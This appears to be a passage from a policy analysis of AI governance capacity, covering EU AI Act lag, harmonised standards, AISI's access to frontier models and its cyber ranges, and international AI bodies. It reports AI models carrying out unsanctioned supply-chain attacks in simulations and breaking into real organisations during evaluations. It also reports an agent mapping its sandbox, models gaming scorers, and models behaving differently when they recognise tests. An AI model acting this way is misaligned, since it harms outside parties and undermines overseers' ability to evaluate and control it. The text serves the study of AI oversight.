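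In the US, the measured lag can depend heavily on what counts as a binding response. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. If that counts, the lag for those models was very short, but if only a federal law written for AI counts, the lag is still growing. Counting state laws gives a lag in between, since California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

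Ramzanali and Lenhart call relying on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt". They argue that each such fix saves time now but makes the whole body of law harder to build on. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within weeks, after informal negotiations. Lag doesn't measure how long a rule lasts or whether anyone can challenge it, so this would be one of the best responses on record if judged by lag alone.

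The starting date is open to argument too. Congress passed the first federal aviation law in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and the US created a federal telephone regulator 58 years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent. By that standard, the AI Act came quickly. It would be fairer to count from when each technology came into wide use, which would make the early aviation regulators look much less slow. Hardly anyone flew in 1903, so a regulator would have had little to do for most of those 23 years, whereas ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

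### Turning months into doublings

If AI time horizons double every four months, they double 8 times during the EU's 32-month lag and grow by a factor of 256. If they double every seven months, they double about 4.6 times and grow by a factor of about 24.

The 61-fold growth that METR measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out about 29 months apart, falls between the two.

Converting months into doublings magnifies any disagreement about endpoints. The political agreement on the AI Act and the start of its enforcement are less than three years apart. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold from the release of ChatGPT to the agreement, and 2,048-fold from the release to the start of enforcement.

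A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to a model with a five-hour time horizon as well as to one with a five-minute time horizon, so it doesn't follow that the EU's rules were dozens or hundreds of times out of date when they took effect. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the total lag measured from that release is minus five days.

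Broad rules can also cover new kinds of systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines from 2026 in which the Commission explains how the Act's high-risk category applies, without amendment, to AI agents, which carry out linked actions with little supervision. If several agents work together for a high-risk purpose, the Commission would treat them as a single system, so a company could not escape the rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the amount of training computation above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risks, without a new law.

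This flexibility has limits. Although the 2021 proposal was broad, lawmakers still had to add a whole chapter for general-purpose models. The finished Act didn't specifically ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers added that ban in July 2026, citing the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption, and it applies from 2 December 2026. Someone whose classmates used one of these "nudification" apps in 2025 was still waiting for the ban, so the date of the original Act doesn't measure the delay they faced.

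A broad rule may also leave companies unsure what they have to do. The guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft two years after the Act became law, so some of the lag had shifted from passing the law to explaining it. Technical standards are supposed to provide much of the remaining detail.

### What JTC 21 was asked to deliver

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or keeping records of its faults. If a company follows a harmonised standard, EU law presumes that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but then they have to make the case themselves.

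Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission's request, made in May 2023, covered ten areas, including risk management, training data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards are for high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

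The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. The European Parliament reports that the committee also missed the second, August 2025, but a presentation in a Council of the European Union document gives the second deadline as August 2026.

The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. That was about ten months late by the Parliament's version of the second deadline, but several weeks early by the Council's.

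Publication did not give the standard legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before putting a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286 entered into force on 14 October, 94 days after adoption. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the reference five days later.

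The first standard with legal effect came about 41 months after the Commission's request. The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to publication. The committee has some excuse, because its experts spent more than the first year writing standards for an Act that lawmakers were still changing.

The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which they comment and vote on a draft. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft that covers logging, was due to reach this stage on 12 February 2025 and reached it on 28 May 2026, 470 days late. The entry lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

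National members of CEN and CENELEC normally vote on a draft standard at the enquiry stage and again, in a formal vote, on the revised text before publication. To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry had a positive result. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The two organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

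Leaving critics' comments for the next edition may be worthwhile, since companies can use an imperfect standard while the committee improves it. But it complicates comparisons of how long standards take, because a standard that took 30 months and deferred those comments is not equivalent to one that took 36 months and resolved them.

### How late standards moved the law

Late standards helped delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) sets out the old and new dates for the two groups of systems.

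| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the regulation's recitals, lawmakers gave two main reasons for the 16-month delay. Standards and other guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The delay therefore can't all be attributed to JTC 21, because some countries would have had nobody ready to supervise the companies even if the committee had delivered everything on time.

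The Commission's original proposal, made in November 2025 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, tied the law's start date more closely to standards. As Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, describes it, a transition period would have begun once standards and other specifications were available, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible start for stand-alone systems. Late standards would have delayed the law, up to that limit. The final version has fixed dates, so a late standard now leaves companies less time to prepare.

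If the logging standard is published on 30 May 2027 and the Commission then takes as long as it did with EN 18286, the standard will gain legal effect at the start of September. Companies with stand-alone systems would then have only about three months to use it before their duties begin.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus kept the original dates for the rules on general-purpose models and for most transparency duties. The postponement of other rules therefore does not add to the lag for ChatGPT.

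The Omnibus went from proposal to entry into force in about eight months, and took effect six days before the first duties for high-risk systems would have begun. In a dataset of legislative speed, it would count as evidence that the EU was getting faster, even though its main effect was to delay other rules.

### Standards from NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues voluntary guidance on AI. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release but two years after Congress asked for it. In July 2024, it added a profile for generative AI, which lists twelve risks and suggests ways to manage them. Both the profile and the AI Act's entry into force came 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

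NIST finished the generative AI profile within the 270 days that President Biden had allowed. This was easier because NIST didn't need the agreement of national standards bodies from across Europe, and no company faced a fine for ignoring the result. A chart of NIST's dates beside JTC 21's would compare advice with documents that affect legal liability.

Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, also write AI standards through a joint committee. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it, as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services have done. The standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025, 19 months after the first. Until then, companies could get certificates while the specific requirements for those issuing them were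 unfinished.

JTC 21 has adopted several ISO/IEC standards for Europe, but it wrote its own on quality management. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue goals it largely sets itself, whereas the AI Act addresses the risks a particular product poses to people's health, safety and rights. An international standard can therefore exist for years without filling the gap in European law.

A count of only JTC 21's publications would miss standards from other bodies. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published one on AI security in January 2026. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), it covers generative AI and sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the end of a system's life.

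### What a count of standards leaves out

The simplest measure is the number of documents. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, lists 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The 18 include technical reports, which contain no requirements, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The number of drafts is an even weaker measure, since a committee can increase it by splitting one document in two.

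Counting the standards cited in EU law gives a much lower figure. By October 2026 there was only one, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A company that follows it gets no such presumption for its risk management or logging. This count is better than the number of publications because the Commission has checked each cited standard against the law. Listing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and recording which ones a cited standard covers could improve it further.

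Lateness can only be measured against a deadline. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission relies instead on the code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity. Because no standard has been requested for frontier models, none can be late, and a table of days late would omit these models even though the pace of AI matters most for them.

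The number of certified companies shows whether anyone uses a standard. But companies that already manage their work well get certified most easily, and others may want a certificate mainly because customers ask for it. A rising total could mean that practice is improving or that more companies are paying to document what they already did. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the same companies' faults and incidents before and after certification.

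Counting who sits on a standards committee is useful because the members decide what the standard requires. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, but they also benefit from undemanding rules. According to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU bodies, one complainant had questioned the Commission about JTC 21's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November. The committee has also set up a task group to broaden participation. Even a full membership list would not show who writes the drafts or which company pays an independent consultant. It could also include a charity volunteer who attends one meeting in five and may have little influence.

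These counts don't show whether a standard's tests work on current AI systems. EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company organises its work. An auditor can confirm that staff followed the company's testing procedure and filed the results, but still not know whether the test would find a dangerous fault.

If a standard names a particular test, that test may be useless by the time the standard has legal effect, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and EN 18286 took more than three. A standard that requires only "appropriate" testing will last longer, but two companies can meet it with tests of very different quality. Vaguer standards are also easier to finish on time, and a count of publications gives them the same weight as specific ones.

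Researchers could test a technical standard directly by planting known faults in a current AI system and giving it to several auditors, who would apply the standard without knowing what the faults are. The share of faults they find would measure how well the standard works, and the differences between auditors would show how much it leaves to their judgment. Repeating the test every year with newer systems would show how quickly the standard becomes less effective.

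## Measuring what public evaluators can test

Testing is the only way to find out whether a technical standard or a company's safeguards work on current AI systems, and few governments can do it themselves. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many governments rely on big technology companies to police their own products, and it describes Britain's AISI as a blueprint for other countries.

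An evaluator's headcount and budget reveal little about what it can test. A skilled team may have no access to the newest model, get access only a day before release, or have only tests that the model passes easily. Six measures, taken together, are more informative.

| Measure | What to count | What was public in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of frontier releases that the evaluator tests before release | Names of some models, but an incomplete list from ministers |
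| Depth of access | What evaluators can switch off, read or inspect | Conditions of particular tests |
| Days allowed | Time between receiving a model and its release | Hints from spokespeople |
| Headroom | Whether the hardest tests are still too hard for the model | Detailed results for some tests |
| Containment | How often a model affects anything outside its test | Descriptions of test set-ups, and reports of some failures |
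| Effect | Releases that a company changed or delayed because of a result | General claims by government |

Public evidence is best for headroom, because evaluators publish many of their results. It is most limited for days allowed and effect, because both depend on private dealings between an evaluator and a company. The company may not want its release schedule known, and an evaluator that relies on the company's goodwill has reason to be discreet.

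### Which models AISI gets to test

Coverage is the share of released frontier models that an evaluator tested before release. In an early account of its work, AISI said only that it had conducted "several" pre-deployment tests, which is too vague to calculate coverage. But in autumn 2026 a dispute over access led officials and companies to name individual models, so we can roughly estimate coverage for those months.

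AISI gets models under voluntary agreements, so a company can withhold one. Anthropic did this on 1 September, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had no part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A government spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just a week earlier.

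Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this and got no response (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't specify all of them. His statement also doesn't establish that AISI began testing Argon before its release. Google had already announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026), but few customers could use it at first. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2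 Astra and said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
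| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

On the strictest reading, AISI tested two of the seven, or 29%. Counting Gemini 4 Argon raises the rate to 43%. If Politico's sources were wrong and AISI also tested the three September models, the rate would be 86%. These seven are only the releases that came up in the dispute, and a full list of frontier models could move the rate in either direction.

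The change in the rate during September is more informative than its final value. On 3 September AISI had tested one of two models, or 50%. By 22 September, if the reports are correct, it had tested one of five, or 20%. Its coverage fell because of a decision at Anthropic and a request from Washington, and AISI's staff, tests and computers could have stayed the same throughout.

For an evaluator without legal powers, coverage depends heavily on its relations with companies and their home government. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of AISI's skill, but it is still relevant to governance capacity, because even a skilled evaluator cannot tell its government anything about a model it cannot get. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that AISI had done nothing wrong, but it also means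 that hiring more people in London would not have helped. Narayan said he was confident about access to the latest models, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

A coverage rate also counts every test equally. An evaluator could reach 100% by spending an afternoon on each release, or by testing every model for hacking and none for help with biological weapons. A table with models in the rows and types of risk in the columns would be more useful, because it would show which risks had not been tested for each model.

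Even that table would leave out models that companies use internally and never release. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so it does not count as a release. Such a model can still do harm, since it may already be running inside the company with access to the company's systems.

### Testing by the US government

In the US, an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models and gave CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, a role in it. A month earlier, The Star had reported that the Trump administration was considering rules similar to Britain's for vetting models.

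Early access may be less voluntary in practice than it is in law. The government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's newest models in the same month as the order, and according to ITPro, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to help end the controls. After that, a company is unlikely to see a request for early access as entirely optional.

An unnamed senior official, quoted in ITPro, said that reviewing American models before foreign partners see them had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is literally true, the US government was reviewing nearly all American frontier models while AISI's coverage of them was falling. But the official didn't name the models, and a review could be anything from a meeting to a week of experiments. The request to hold back the September models reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director,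 which is part of the White House, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Counting only CAISI's tests could therefore leave out reviews done elsewhere in government.

Coverage is worth calculating both for each public evaluator and for all of them together. If US officials tested Mythos 5.1 and AISI did not, the combined rate did not fall, but the British government would still have had to rely on someone else's findings.

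### What evaluators can see, and for how long

With the least access, evaluators use the same finished product as an ordinary customer, with all its safeguards. They may also get a version with some safeguards switched off, or a record of the model's reasoning. With deeper access, they could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its training data, or the company's own test results.

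OpenAI let AISI switch off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block hacking. AISI wanted to find out what the model would attempt without them (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A customer could not have run this test. But a test with the filters off doesn't show how well they work, so a thorough evaluator also needs access to the model with the filters on. An account of how deeply evaluators can test should list what they could do with each model, because a single label such as "full access" would hide these differences.

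The public knows less about how many days evaluators are given for testing. The spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", which places some of the testing close to the release but doesn't show when AISI received the model.

Time matters more as models take on longer tasks. In one AISI test, described below, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours per attempt. At that pace, an evaluator running attempts one after another would complete fewer than four in a week and need about three weeks for twelve. The evaluator can run attempts side by side if the company supplies enough computing power, so the number of days has to be considered together with the amount of use the company allows. People then have to read the transcripts. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

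### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company over a long period, and so could see models the company never releases. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

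Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing a law that would give embedded evaluators access like that of employees, according to Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block a release or even a model's use inside the company. The proposals would bind Amodei himself, which counts in their favour, although a rich company can also bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small competitor.

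A company can make a pledge before it has the capacity to carry it out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, lists work with third-party evaluators among the measures that Anthropic already had in place. This could mean a permanent team with its own desks or a contractor who tests one model for two weeks. To measure progress on the pledges, one would count the evaluators at each company and record which systems they can access and whether they may publish without the company's approval.

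It also matters who pays embedded evaluators and who can dismiss them. American bank supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, and a persistent worry is that the examiners come to share the bank's view. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company has more reason to be agreeable than a bank examiner does. Because these evaluators would be private organisations, their work adds to a government's capacity only if the government learns what they find and can act on it.

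### The ceiling of METR's tasks

A test has headroom when it is too hard for the model. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, shows what happens when headroom runs out. METR is a non-profit, but public evaluators also use its measure.

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take skilled people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty about this one model equals nearly 11 months of progress.

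The problem comes from the curve METR fits to its results. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and a suite's five longest tasks each take 16 hours.

| True time horizon | Chance of completing a 16-hour task | Expected successes on five tasks |
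|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 |
| 32 hours | 67% | 3.3 |
| 64 hours | 80% | 4.0 |
| 128 hours | 89% | 4.4 |
| 256 hours | 94% | 4.7 |

Each row represents a doubling of capability. The first doubling adds almost one success, but the last adds only about a quarter of one, which luck on a single task would easily hide. The shorter tasks do little to distinguish these models because all of the models complete nearly all of them. If a model completed every task in the suite, its results would fit any time horizon above some minimum equally well, so METR could report only a lower bound.

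A series of lower bounds cannot show a trend. If one model scores "at least 16 hours" in May and another scores "at least 16 hours" in September, capability may have stayed the same or doubled several times. Plotting both at 16 hours would make progress appear to have stopped, even if capability had kept growing.

Time horizon estimates can also depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. The estimate is lower if such attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings or roughly 18 months of progress at the recent rate. METR called the figures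 not robust. At the start of September, this was still the latest measurement on its public tracker.

METR could add longer tasks, but these are expensive because it has to measure how long people take to complete them. Suppose it added 20 tasks that each take 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and paid three people to attempt each one. That would take 9,600 hours of skilled labour, or more than five years of work for one person. The ceiling would rise from 16 hours to 160, but if the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, they would reach the new ceiling in about 13 months.

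This limit also affects the earlier section that converted regulatory lag into doublings of the time horizon. For time horizons beyond 16 hours, that conversion relies on extending the old trend, because the measurements no longer confirm it.

### Five months to build and five hours to solve

AISI has had the same problem with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges and reported on the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

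Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. It succeeds if it obtains the stored, scrambled password for the research network's main administrator account.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route to the goal, so a failed attempt showed that the model had missed it. Because this range had no planted route, a failure might mean that the model is weak or that the network is secure, and only a success is conclusive.

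AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in the five months an evaluator spends building a test, so a range that is just hard enough for current models when work begins will be too easy when it opens.

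| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rate jumped from zero to 100% between two generations of models. That shows the newer models are better at this task but not by how much, and the success rate can't distinguish between the two Astras. Time and cost still can, because the later model was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much. An evaluator can therefore keep using a range for a while after models begin to solve it every time, but a faster solution does not show what the model could do on a harder network.

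AISI caused some of the missing headroom itself. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct this and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The corrected range will probably be harder, but nobody knows yet whether it will be hard enough.

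The range was easier than a real company's network in other ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching for intruders. The simulated company had no cloud services or real employees. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI believes the models can probably do more than it observed, since a larger budget or a human helper might improve the results. These views are compatible because the test gives a minimum for what the models can do on this network but doesn't show how they would do on a different one.

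### Keeping a test contained

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its cyber evaluations, and AISI also had an incident that month. An evaluator's capacity therefore includes the ability to keep a model from reaching anything outside the test.

The natural indicator is the number of escapes divided by the number of test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had found the three break-ins after reviewing 141,000 runs. That rate is tiny, but a single escape can do a lot of damage. The rate also covers only the escapes that somebody noticed, so an evaluator that starts searching its old records more carefully will report more escapes and appear to have become less safe.

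AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off. For its tests of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, it simulated everything, which was safer. A tool called Petri used other language models to generate the responses a real computer system would give, so GPT-6 Astra never attacked a real website.

A simulation of this kind is very safe, but the model may recognise that it is not real. AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a pass is stronger evidence of how a model behaves in conditions like the test's than of how it behaves elsewhere.

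More realistic tests would reduce this problem but are usually more dangerous. Even a closed environment can reveal a good deal. In an April 2026 post, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI described an AI agent running in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified a staff member and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An evaluator could publish how often models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. This would miss models that notice without mentioning it, but a rising figure would be a reason to trust the other results less.

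### Whether results change anything

The British government says in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI is "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before many people use their systems. To turn that claim into an indicator, AISI would have to record each serious finding and whether the company then changed the model, strengthened its safeguards, delayed the release or did nothing.

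GPT-6 Astra shows why the record is necessary. Before its release, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) without being asked and against targets outside the test's limits. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never carried out such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour. This sequence of events doesn't show whether OpenAI ignored the finding, improved the safeguards in response, or already had safeguards that were good enough.

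Counting delayed releases does not show how much influence a public evaluator has. According to KTVU, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Both delays might appear in a tally of safety measures, but neither is evidence of a public evaluator's influence. AISI could also have a large effect without ever changing a release, if companies fix problems before they submit a model because they know AISI will look for them.

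A result can also be useful to people outside the company. After the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks done in 2025 or earlier as out of date. AISI shared the findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before his 30 November call for international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. An indicator that counts only changed releases would leave out both of these uses.

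Evaluators may also report findings that nobody knows how to act on. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI's two directors saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

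In this version of the pacing problem, safety research lags behind, so giving AISI more models, more time and harder tests would not be enough. An evaluator that finds a dangerous fault normally expects the company to repair it. If no repair exists, the remaining options are to restrict the model or keep it off the market, and AISI has no power to order either.

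## Measuring international coordination

If AISI finds a dangerous fault in an American model, only the company or the US government can do much about it. Most governments are in a similar position, because a handful of companies in the US and China build nearly all frontier models. Governance capacity therefore depends partly on what countries can agree on.

By late 2026 governments had created several international bodies for AI and signed a series of declarations. These are easy to count, but the totals are weak evidence of what countries could do together in an emergency.

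### Bodies, signatures and meetings

| Body or agreement | Participants | US | China | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Completed its first guidance in July |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | – | – | Has issued a preliminary report |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Open | Open | Met for the first time in July |
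| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | No | Yes | China and Russia have approved the agreement |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Open for endorsement |
| Paris Call | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 other organisations | No | No | Open for endorsement |
| US-China incident channel | 2 countries | Yes | Yes | Still being set up in November |
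| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, UK and Japan | Signed | No | Not in force in September |

Apart from the UN's own bodies, only the incident channel includes both the US and China.

The International Network connects public evaluators, including AISI and CAISI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

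The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, as the UN's climate panel does. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, the US and Paraguay voted against. The panel has since issued a preliminary report, and governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July. This is a short record, but the climate panel published its first assessment in 1990 and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. A good indicator for the AI panel would be how often governments cite its findings when they change a law or a budget.

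WAICO's membership has grown quickly. Twenty-nine countries were the first to sign its founding agreement, in Shanghai on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The total had reached 38 by November, when China became the first member to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia followed on 18 November.

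The number of signatories rose by 31% in four months, but none of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU. Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports that China has invited the European Commission to join, citing a Brussels news site. If the Commission accepted, it would add only one to the count but would probably change the organisation more than the last nine signatories did.

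At least one news report has overstated Finland and Norway's proposal for an international body. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting, describes 22 states proposing a global agency with the power to monitor AI. The proposal, published as the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories but covers only 20 countries, because two signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he has left the form open.

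Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the six countries whose leaders signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September call, so the two declarations together have 26 national signatures from 21 countries.

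Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. The companies that joined promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut down their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked effective means of enforcement.

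### Scoring depth

A better measure would distinguish a promise to talk from a duty that somebody can enforce. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three colleagues proposed rating international agreements on three dimensions:

- **Obligation:** how far the agreement legally binds the states that join it.
- **Precision:** how clearly its rules define what those states must do.
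- **Delegation:** how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules or settle disputes.

An agreement can score high on one dimension and low on another. The arms control treaties between the US and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, down to the number of missiles, but neither side would have let a court rule on violations.

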